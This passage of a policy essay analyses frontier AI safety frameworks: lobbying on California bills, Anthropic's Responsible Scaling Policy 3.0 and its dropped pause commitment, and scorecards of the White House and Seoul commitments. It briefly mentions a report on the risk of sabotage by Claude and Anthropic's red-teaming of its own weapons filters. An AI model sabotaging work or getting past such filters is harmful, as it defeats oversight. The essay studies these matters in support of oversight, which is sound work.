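| Maple | Before publication, a model that nobody has cleared for release; afterwards, nothing | Protect the weights until publication, and test modified versions before publishing |
| Nettle, using Larch's servers | Access that Larch can cut off | Protect the credentials |
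| Nettle, running its own copy of Larch's model | The same as from Larch | Protect the copy to Larch's standard |

A single rule covers almost all of this. Whoever holds the weights of a model above a stated capability threshold must protect them to a stated standard until the weights are public. Larch must follow this rule throughout, Maple until it publishes its weights, and Nettle only if it has a copy of Larch's model. The companies' duties differ because their situations differ, and no company decides whether the rule applies to it.

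If the rule instead told each company to protect its weights "as appropriate to its business model", Maple and Nettle would get the adjustment they need. But Larch could also use that freedom to decide that strict protection slows its engineers down too much, even though its product gives it no reason for an exception. Differences between products therefore support tailoring duties to a company's role, but don't by themselves support letting companies decide whether to meet those duties.

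Lawmakers can write this kind of tailoring into a rule with fixed criteria. In its July letter, Anthropic suggested that a modified model count as new if the modification cost at least $10 million or 10% of the cost of the original, whichever was greater. If Nettle spent $15 million modifying a model that had cost $100 million to train, it would become the developer of a new model. If the original had cost $200 million, it wouldn't. The thresholds are debatable, but they would leave Nettle no room to argue about whether it had met them.

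Product differences do justify some freedom in how companies meet a duty. Two companies with different computer systems may need different controls to get the same protection, which is partly why Schuett and colleagues put weight security in the middle of their range. Lawmakers will also fail to foresee some business models. For example, if a company gives its weights to fifty universities under contract, it's unclear whether those weights count as public. A good rule would be flexible enough to let such a company propose an equivalent form of protection, but would leave the decision to a regulator.

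Many of the differences between existing frameworks have little to do with products. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both keep the weights of their leading models closed, but OpenAI gives a number for how much AI would have to speed up research to reach its Critical threshold, while Google DeepMind removed the number it once gave. In another publication, the Frontier Model Forum itself argues that companies should harmonise how they implement their frameworks, so that outsiders can compare them and know what counts as adequate.

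### Cost and conflicting rules

The biggest developers have largely conceded that they can afford safety rules. After applying its policy to two major product launches, Anthropic told the legislature that the burden was reasonable for a company able to train a model costing over $100 million, the bill's threshold. A year later, in a statement about its letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI (2025) said that large firms can absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often can't. This is a good reason to exempt small firms, but not large ones like OpenAI.

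Even if a rule is too burdensome, giving companies discretion may not be the remedy. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Anthropic asked for 15 days because it thought the shorter deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident. If that's right, a longer deadline would solve the problem and still be a fixed rule.

Companies also complained that the bill would leave them unsure what the law required. Anthropic objected that the proposed state agency had a broad but vague mandate, and the coalition behind the SIIA letter warned that uncertainty would discourage innovation. But companies can't easily ask for both certainty and flexibility, because certainty usually comes from specific rules. Schuett and colleagues favor broad principles partly because they assume rich companies can cope with some uncertainty, so companies that say they can't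 cope strengthen the case for specific rules.

Complaints about conflicting jurisdictions come mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier models. It wrote that federal agencies have the expertise on national security, that states would compete with them for scarce specialists, and that a patchwork of state laws would weaken America's lead over China. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). This was slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing rules on biological and other weapons, though it hardly objected to the duties themselves.

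Rules can differ without conflicting. If one state requires an incident report within 15 days and another requires it within 72 hours, a company that reports within 72 hours obeys both. The rules would conflict if one government required the company to publish test results that another ordered it to keep secret. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI mentioned about 1,000 bills in state legislatures but didn't name two rules that a company couldn't obey together. Duplicate paperwork still wastes time, and common standards would reduce it. But a common standard can be as strict as lawmakers like, so this argument is about who should write the rules and has little bearing on how much discretion they should leave companies.

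The case for replacing state rules depends on what would replace them. OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had either signed the EU's Code of Practice, as OpenAI had, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for national security risks. The Code is tied to duties in EU law, while a federal agreement could require demanding tests or very little, depending on what was negotiated.

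OpenAI went further in its submission to the federal AI Action Plan that year. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*, it wanted federal law to override state AI laws, and offered to share data with the government voluntarily in exchange. That would end any conflict between state rules by removing the rules themselves. Anthropic also preferred federal regulation in principle, but it told Newsom that Congress was unlikely to act in time, and it did not treat its preference as a reason for California to do nothing.

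### Which binding rules companies have supported

At least one AI company, Anthropic, has asked for some regulation. In July 2024 it wrote that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and it offered to support SB 1047 if the legislature made all the changes it requested. The legislature made many of them, and in August Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain.

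In 2025 Anthropic went further and endorsed California's Senate Bill 53, welcoming its reliance on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 much narrower than its predecessor and its approach very light-touch.

| Company and date | What it supported | Type of rule | Who sets the content |
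|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2024 | A duty to publish and follow a protocol, with liability if a poor one contributes to a catastrophe | Management-based, with liability after harm | The company, though a court may judge it after a catastrophe |
| Anthropic, 2025 | SB 53 | Management-based, with disclosure | The company |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Treating a federal agreement or the EU's Code as compliance with state law | Depends on which one the company chooses | The company and a federal agency, or the EU |

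Anthropic thus supported management-based rules on both occasions, the binding rules that leave the most to the company. But it also wanted companies to have a reason to write good protocols even though no official would approve them. If a catastrophe occurred, a court could consider the quality of the company's protocol when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

How well this would work depends on how much a company can lose. The bill's definition of a catastrophe included mass casualties and damage of more than $500 million. If a company worth $50 billion contributes to a disaster that costs $500 billion, it can lose at most a tenth of that amount, so the threat of liability gives it much less reason to be careful than the public would want. Liability also applies only after a disaster, and the frameworks exist to prevent disasters that nobody could repair.

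OpenAI's position has moved. In its 2024 letter, it listed three federal bills it supported. By its description, they would back the government's AI Safety Institute, widen access to research resources and train workers, but none would have required a developer to make a model safer. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. This fits its earlier view that Washington should regulate, and goes beyond its earlier offer of voluntary data sharing. But a mandatory rule can still leave the content to each developer, as SB 53 does, so the word "mandatory" alone doesn't establish which type of rule OpenAI wants.

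### Explanations from self-interest

Flexibility also saves companies money and trouble, because a company with a loose framework can skip an expensive test or release a model sooner without breaking its commitments. The industry was worried about legal exposure. Opponents of SB 1047 wrote in a coalition letter, published by the technology trade association CCIA (2024), that the bill imposed "untenable liability risks" on developers.

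Voluntary frameworks might also help companies avoid stricter laws. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of how this can work. In the model, people who want a stricter law have to spend time and money to get it, so a company can do just enough voluntarily that campaigning is no longer worthwhile.

Suppose a law against a factory's pollution would be worth $10 million to the people who live nearby, and campaigning for it would cost them $4 million. They would campaign, and end up $6 million better off. But if the factory first made a voluntary cut worth $7 million to them, the law would add only $3 million, less than the cost of the campaign, so they wouldn't campaign. They would be $7 million better off instead of $6 million, and the factory would avoid the further cut the law would have required.

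Forestalling a law can therefore leave everyone better off. But the residents in the example can tell that the air is cleaner, while people can't see whether a safety framework has made an AI model less dangerous. A company could discourage a campaign just as well with a framework worth $1 million to the public if people believed it was worth $7 million.

A self-interested reason may still be a good one. Biological tests are immature, whether or not that benefits the companies. To judge whether the stated reasons are the companies' real motives, we can ask what we would expect to see if they were and if they weren't.

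If immature science is the real reason, companies should resist detailed rules for capability thresholds but accept them for duties that everyone understands. The record is mixed. Anthropic asked the legislature to narrow the bill's whistleblower protections and to drop identity checks on large customers of cloud providers. Neither request had much to do with the difficulty of measuring what a model can do. Anthropic's reasons were that the whistleblower clause was broad enough to invite spurious complaints and that the customer checks duplicated federal requirements. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) noted that the big technology companies said little about the whistleblower protections, even in long letters from Meta, Microsoft and Google. But Anthropic also proposed that courts should hold a weak protocol against a developer after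 a catastrophe, which suggests that avoiding lawsuits was not its only aim.

Each company's objections also matched its own business. Meta, which published its weights, objected to duties on open source providers. OpenAI, which didn't have that problem, objected to state regulation. Anthropic, which already had a policy much like the one the bill required, was the most favorable. Self-interest would explain this pattern, but so would the fact that companies know their own circumstances best. Supporting a law isn't proof of public spirit either, since a law that requires what Anthropic already does would require little change from Anthropic and more from its less careful rivals.

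Some of the bill's opponents did not sell AI models. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote that the bill still had "substantial problems" after the legislature amended it. But in its letter, OpenAI quoted the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, as saying that high-tech innovation drives California's prosperity, so local economic interests may have influenced politicians too.

The timing of revisions would be more informative. If companies keep their frameworks loose because the science is young, the frameworks should become more exact as tests improve, regardless of what legislators are doing. If companies use frameworks to forestall regulation, they should strengthen them when a strict law looks likely to pass and relax them when that becomes less likely. Comparing the dates of revisions with the progress of bills and advances in testing could help distinguish these explanations.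 Major incidents would complicate the comparison because they can make legislators and safety teams act at the same time.

The most direct evidence would be a company's internal record of why it changed a particular phrase. Suppose a company replaces "will" with "may" in its commitment to run a certain test. It might well have both an engineer's note that the test gives unreliable results, which would support its stated reason, and a lawyer's note that the old wording could lose it a lawsuit, which would be evidence against that reason.

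## Why did Anthropic give up its commitment to pause?

Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause because it concluded that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead. Its leaders also thought the commitment might soon apply. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, published a long account of his reasons when version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy came out on 24 February 2026. He had worked with METR on the original idea of safety frameworks in 2023, so he was partly criticising his own design. His account is an insider's defence, but it includes some awkward admissions, and outsiders can check parts of it against what Anthropic did later that year.

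### What the old policy required

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a "public commitment" that Anthropic would not train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and when a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have the matching safeguards in place or pause. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, because it could no longer show convincingly that its newest model added little to the risk from biological and similar weapons. People generally understood that the fourth level, which was still undefined, would require protecting the model weights from government-backed hackers.

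The policy also had a competitor clause, usually called the escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how this clause broadened. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards whenever another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate.

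From then on, the promise to pause depended on how careful Anthropic's rivals were. But this condition was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was unconditional. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Anthropic had been loosening other parts of the policy since 2024. Version 2.0 replaced tests chosen in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because teams had been prioritizing frequent tests over good ones. Version 2.2 stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent skilled employees from stealing a model.

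### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, lists the two side by side. One threshold concerns a model that could replace the few specialists able to develop a new biological weapon. If a model reaches this threshold, Anthropic will extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses of the model and advise policymakers on detecting such threats. For the industry, it recommends much stricter safeguards, which even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to get past. That probably means Security Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Williams and Freund describe that level as protection against theft by states.

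| | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards for a dangerous model aren't ready | Anthropic pauses, unless it uses the escape clause | Anthropic decides whether the benefits justify the risk, and publishes its reasons |
| Government hackers might steal the weights | Anthropic must protect against them at higher capability levels | Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect against them |
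| Rivals have weaker safeguards | Anthropic starts from strict safeguards and may lower them | Anthropic starts from looser safeguards and raises them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
| A model speeds up AI research | The first threshold is doing the work of an entry-level researcher | The only threshold is much higher, roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It weakened its commitment to build stronger ones later.

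In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish more. Every three to six months it must issue a Risk Report covering all its public models and the riskiest of those that only its staff use. In each report, it must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals' models already pose similar risks, the report must be approved by its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. Anthropic also maintains a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It will report its progress towards these goals, but says they are "not hard commitments".

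Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it is about to develop a model that reaches the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic can't match their safeguards. Neither promise covers what seems the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

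### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky first argues that pausing alone would help Anthropic's rivals. He thinks some companies just behind Anthropic would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning, and might find it easier to raise money and recruit. Anthropic could also lose influence, because a proposal that everyone slow down is more credible when it comes from the leader. He says a pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he can't specify them well enough in advance to turn them into a commitment.

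This argument is more convincing for a long pause than for a short one. Karnofsky thought that meeting the old policy's higher security requirements might mean stopping for years, which could well remove Anthropic from the frontier. A two-month delay would set Anthropic back far less and might still allow time for an important safeguard. The argument also holds only if the world is safer with Anthropic near the front. Each of its rivals can believe the same about itself, and no company will pause if they all do.

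His second argument is about what he calls the "grey zone", the long period when a company can't show whether a risk is low or high. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, and after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The old policy would have required it to pause once it could no longer show that a model was safe enough. But it couldn't have convinced governments at that point that the model was dangerous, so a pause might have looked like a false alarm.

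The grey zone doesn't by itself show that a company should carry on. Regulators often put the burden of proof on whoever wants to sell something risky, and Karnofsky favors a system for AI, modelled partly on American drug regulation, in which developers would have to make the case that their risks are low. He accepts that burden when the whole industry has to meet it, but not for Anthropic alone, so his second argument depends heavily on his first.

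#### The temptation not to find a danger

Karnofsky's third argument is that when a commitment could force a company into a damaging pause, it distorts the judgment of the people who decide whether the pause is required. He says that he and others at Anthropic felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models lacked the capabilities that would have forced a pause. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

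Suppose a company called Rowan has a safety framework. If a model can do a junior researcher's job, the framework requires Rowan to stop until it can protect the weights from government hackers. That protection would take a year and cost $10 billion.

Rowan gives its new model 20 research tasks and counts the threshold as met if the model succeeds at 15. The model clearly succeeds at 13 and clearly fails three. In the other four, it reaches the right conclusion, but the analysis is messy enough that a supervisor would send it back. The framework has no rule for counting these.

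One manager points out that supervisors send back junior researchers' work all the time, so the model has succeeded at 17 tasks. Another says that a job isn't done if somebody else has to fix it, so the model has succeeded at 13. Both readings are sensible, but the first costs $10 billion, and everyone in the room owns shares in Rowan. Even if everyone is honest, they may question the first manager much harder than the second. If they settle on 13, they will probably count the same way when they test the next model.

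Now suppose that meeting the threshold only required Rowan to publish a report and monitor the model more closely. Its managers could comfortably write that the score was somewhere between 13 and 17 and that the model had probably met the threshold. The public would learn more about the risk, but Rowan would keep developing the model even if it was dangerous.

Rowan could also deal with the temptation directly by keeping the year's delay and letting outside experts with no shares in the company judge the four disputed tasks. Karnofsky sees outside review as promising but risky, because few organisations have the expertise and independence, and a company has little recourse if a reviewer who has seen its secrets judges it unfairly. Rowan would also still face a year's delay while its rivals continued. Someone who thinks a lone pause is worthwhile should therefore deal with this temptation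 by keeping the pause and changing who decides.

Anthropic had already faced a real version of Rowan's problem. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) wrote on 10 February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work, but that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, it abolished the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy.

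#### Fixed promises and the wrong work

Karnofsky also argues that fixed promises can lead companies to work on the wrong things. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic concentrated on a few security measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to copy a huge file of weights unnoticed. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. The next level's requirements were so hard to meet that staff could either try projects unlikely to succeed or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline didn't arrive.

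He thinks a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons, which required many departments to work together. For the Roadmap, the company therefore asked the people who would do the work whether each goal was achievable.

This reason would hold even if Anthropic had no rivals. But it only supports choosing better targets, because Anthropic could still have promised to delay its next model if it missed a feasible security goal. Karnofsky thinks that embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews are enough incentive to meet such goals, and that stronger penalties make it harder to drop a goal that turns out to be a mistake. He concedes that the new policy doesn't force a company to write a good Risk Report or Roadmap. He relies instead on committed employees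 and on outsiders who compare different companies' reports.

### Broken promises and missing regulation

Some critics had relied on the old promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic broke promises that had influenced people's decisions, making it harder for anyone to trust AI companies in future. He gave Anthropic credit for admitting this in advance. In a second post with the same title, he advised readers to treat version 3.0 as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time.

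Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions, and that companies won't correct bad commitments if people treat every loosening as dishonourable. He says he would have wanted a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected that reaction. This is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke its own rules, but a weaker one to people who, for example, took a job there because they believed the company would pause. Anthropic benefited from seeming more committed than it was, and Karnofsky's admission about the misleading impression supports their complaint.

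Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment but use the escape clause instead of pausing, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could openly drop the commitment and offer something in return, which is the option they prefer. They were less troubled than other critics partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

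They still see a loss in giving up the commitment. Breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and pausing to honor it would have been a credible sign of danger. If Anthropic admits to a high risk in a Risk Report and then justifies going ahead, it won't provoke the same reaction. Other companies may also copy the weaker commitments without publishing Risk Reports. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

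Williams and Freund suggest smaller promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of what its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability level. These would have been a small burden. Karnofsky's arguments are mostly about promises that would stop the company for a long time, so they give no strong reason to refuse the smaller ones.

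Williams and Freund's most awkward objection for Anthropic is that it isn't doing as much to get a rule that binds every company as its own reasoning requires. If one company can't keep the risk low while others race ahead, they think such a rule is the solution. One reader accused Karnofsky of shirking responsibility for government regulation. Karnofsky agrees that society can't leave safety to the companies, and thinks version 3.0 is a more honest way to tell regulators so than a promise nobody would keep.

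In 2024 Anthropic asked California not to enforce the content of companies' safety protocols, but in its current policy it writes that third parties should probably decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate, which is close to what it opposed then. Its lobbying has been mixed. In October 2026, thezvi argued in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked federal bill drafted by Anthropic was not clearly better than no law, because it would override so much state law. A month later, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, chief executive Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations, and for risk assessments of models that companies use only internally.

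### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic has so far published its Risk Reports roughly on schedule. The first came out with version 3.0 in February, and *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August, near the end of the promised three-to-six-month interval.

Anthropic has also met some Roadmap goals. By April it had finished an internal report on data retention and launched several experimental security projects, though launching a project is an easy goal to meet. A harder goal was to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. By its own assessment in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic met that goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

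Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought pausing was right. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4 required the company to give an unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all regular staff, and to disclose when it redacts the public version.

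The AI research threshold proved especially hard to define. Anthropic first had to explain that the threshold referred to doubling the rate of progress rather than researchers' productivity. If AI normally becomes nine times as powerful in a year, measured by computing power and efficiency together, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one and make AI 81 times as powerful. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools only kept progress steady as other sources of progress ran out, even if progress would have been far slower without the tools.

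Outside review has also begun. Anthropic must commission an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model past the AI research threshold and has significant redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. It gave METR a private version of the August report and other confidential data, although it had not yet declared that threshold met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, more than two months after the report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact confidential information from the review, and METR could disclose whether the redactions had affected its findings.

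Five days later, Anthropic declared that the AI research threshold had been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the declaration from the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. Anthropic based the declaration on "what we expect from future models", and wrote in another document that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not reached the threshold.

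This roughly matches the prediction in Karnofsky's third argument, since Anthropic admitted to a dangerous capability once doing so no longer forced it to stop. But this is weak evidence for the argument, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and so had a legal reason to be frank about its risks. METR's review also suggests that Anthropic may have been slow to recognise the threshold even when no pause was at stake.

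The declaration also suggests that if Anthropic had kept its old policy, it might have had to choose between pausing and using its escape clause less than nine months after it dropped the commitment. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0's new threshold came from the higher of the old policy's two AI research thresholds. But the old threshold concerned what a model could do, so Anthropic could have argued that no existing model had reached it, which is the sort of argument Karnofsky feared.

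On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down anyway. It had moved the start of its next training run from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models. It would also try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help develop its successors. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough, and was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security projects.

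Even after dropping the commitment, Anthropic was willing to do what the old policy had promised and hold back a model because the safeguards weren't ready. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. That is little evidence of how investors would react to a pause lasting years, which is what Karnofsky worried about. Anthropic was also not entirely alone in slowing down, because OpenAI had shelved a model over safety concerns in September.

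Amodei still rejects a general halt. In his essay, quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. He described the training delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. Public pressure may have contributed to the delay. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that their own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led a statement criticising the company's risk-taking, which came out the day before the listing and gathered more than 1,000 signatures. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, which leaves Anthropic to decide how much progress is enough (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week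 delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

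## Do companies keep the commitments they sign?

AI companies have published evidence that they kept a little over half of what they promised the White House in 2023. Most of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments a year later published a safety framework, but xAI's finished version was six months late, and the French developer Mistral still had none in June 2026. Outsiders can't check whether companies kept many of their other promises, because the companies never agreed to publish proof.

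### Scoring the White House commitments

The White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 had done by 31 December 2024.

Wang and colleagues couldn't score the commitments as written, because the White House had not stated what would count as keeping them. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which meant 480 judgments for the 16 companies. For example, one commitment asked companies to empower their trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children, and it became four indicators.

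For each judgment, Wang and colleagues searched the company's own publications, such as blog posts, research papers and system cards, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company got one point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, or 76%, which is low for yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. The whole team discussed the judgments on which the two researchers differed.

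A company's score is its share of the 30 points. OpenAI scored highest with 25 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest with four (13%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. The average was 53.3%, according to the results section of Wang and colleagues' published conference paper, though the abstracts of the paper's various versions give figures from 52% to 54%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
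|---|---|---|
| Helping people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming, or attacking one's own models to find dangers | 3 | 35% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
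| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

All the indicators count equally, so a company earns as much for listing the appropriate uses of its model as for having outside experts attack it. All 16 companies earned the easy points for reporting what their models can do, which they also do to advertise them. Other points were harder to earn. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed their models for every risk on the White House's list, and only those two had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

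The 92% at the top of the table is misleading. Companies that made no audio or image models got most of these points automatically, because they had nothing to label. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%. Without this commitment, the overall average would be 47%.

Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues scored generously, giving credit for any constructive step. Meta's work with two child protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The scoring was stricter when a company's evidence didn't match the promise. Salesforce claimed credit for rewarding people who report security flaws but received none because it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

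The scores may also be too low. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have fully kept the other seven without leaving public evidence. Some of the scored models may not have been covered. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any released at the time, including GPT-4, while Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024. If a July signatory's flagship was weaker than GPT-4, the company could argue that the commitments didn't yet apply.

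An earlier check used a different method and got similar results. On the first anniversary of the commitments, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information and letting outsiders report problems.

### Why protecting model weights came last

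Companies scored lowest on their promise to protect model weights, which matters a great deal for severe risks. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that each company had cybersecurity measures for its weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees could access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of these three indicators, Amazon and Google each met one, and the other eleven companies met none. Together, the 16 companies scored eight out of a possible 48 points, or 17%.

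Wang and colleagues report this figure inconsistently, giving the average as 22.9% in their results section. The difference comes from Palantir, which sells data analysis software. They list it among the 11 companies that scored zero, but give it all three points in their table of detailed scores. With those points included, the total is 11 out of 48, or 22.9%, and only ten companies scored zero.

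Some of these companies may have done little to protect their model weights, but it would be surprising if one as large as IBM or Nvidia let any employee copy a valuable model.

Alternatively, the companies may have kept their measures secret because a detailed description would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness could undermine security, but point out that at least one company met each indicator, so it must be possible to publish something. For example, a company reveals little by stating that only staff who need its model weights can access them.

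The promise to protect model weights may also not have suited some of the companies, because it covers only proprietary, unreleased weights and some signatories largely don't develop models. Meta had to guard the weights of its main models only until it published them. Wang and colleagues gave companies without image models full marks for labelling images, but mostly gave zero for weight security to companies with few or no weights to protect. If they had treated the two commitments alike, the gap between the best and worst results would be smaller. This can't explain every zero, though, because some of the 11, including Apple, build their own models.

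I think the result is good evidence that companies disclose very little about how they protect weights, but weak evidence that the weights are unprotected. Someone deciding whether to trust these companies with a dangerous model would want to know how well the weights are protected.

### Forum members and early signatories

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September.

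Six of the seven July signatories belong to the Forum, so the two groups overlap almost completely. The seventh, the startup Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but its score doesn't suggest that signing early helped by itself.

Joining the Forum might help a company keep its promises, and the Forum's technical reports are partly meant to help with this. But its members are also among the richest and most advanced developers, with more staff to run tests and write about them. The July text named several of their models, so it probably suited their work better than that of a software company like Adobe. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better.

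Membership also raised scores directly, because one indicator gives a point to companies in a forum that shares information about risks. Most of the companies that earned this point did so through the Frontier Model Forum. This indicator accounts for about three percentage points of the 34-point gap.

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024. A researcher could compare how their conduct changed after they joined with how the conduct of a similar company that stayed out changed over the same period. Wang and colleagues scored every company at a single date, so their results can't separate the effect of joining from existing differences between members and non-members.

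### Who met the Seoul deadline

The main Seoul promise is easier to check because it had a deadline and required a public document. The signatories of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

By around the time of that summit, nine of the 16 original signatories had published a framework, some of them in the same week. Magic, which joined later, had one too. xAI had a draft, listed as a draft in METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher counts the fuller version xAI published in August 2025 as six months late. The table shows where things stood in December 2025, when METR counted 20 signatories.

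| Position in December 2025 | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Published something related | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published no framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, Minimax |

IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without covering severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

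If publishing any framework is enough, ten of the original 16 companies eventually kept their promise. But the Seoul text also requires each company to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it chose them, and commit not to develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risk below those thresholds.

Cohere's framework falls short most clearly. METR found no capability thresholds in it and no conditions for halting development or deployment. The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk, so the lack of capability thresholds isn't necessarily a breach. The missing commitment to stop is harder to excuse. Cohere might reply that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but then it could make the commitment with little chance of having to act on it.

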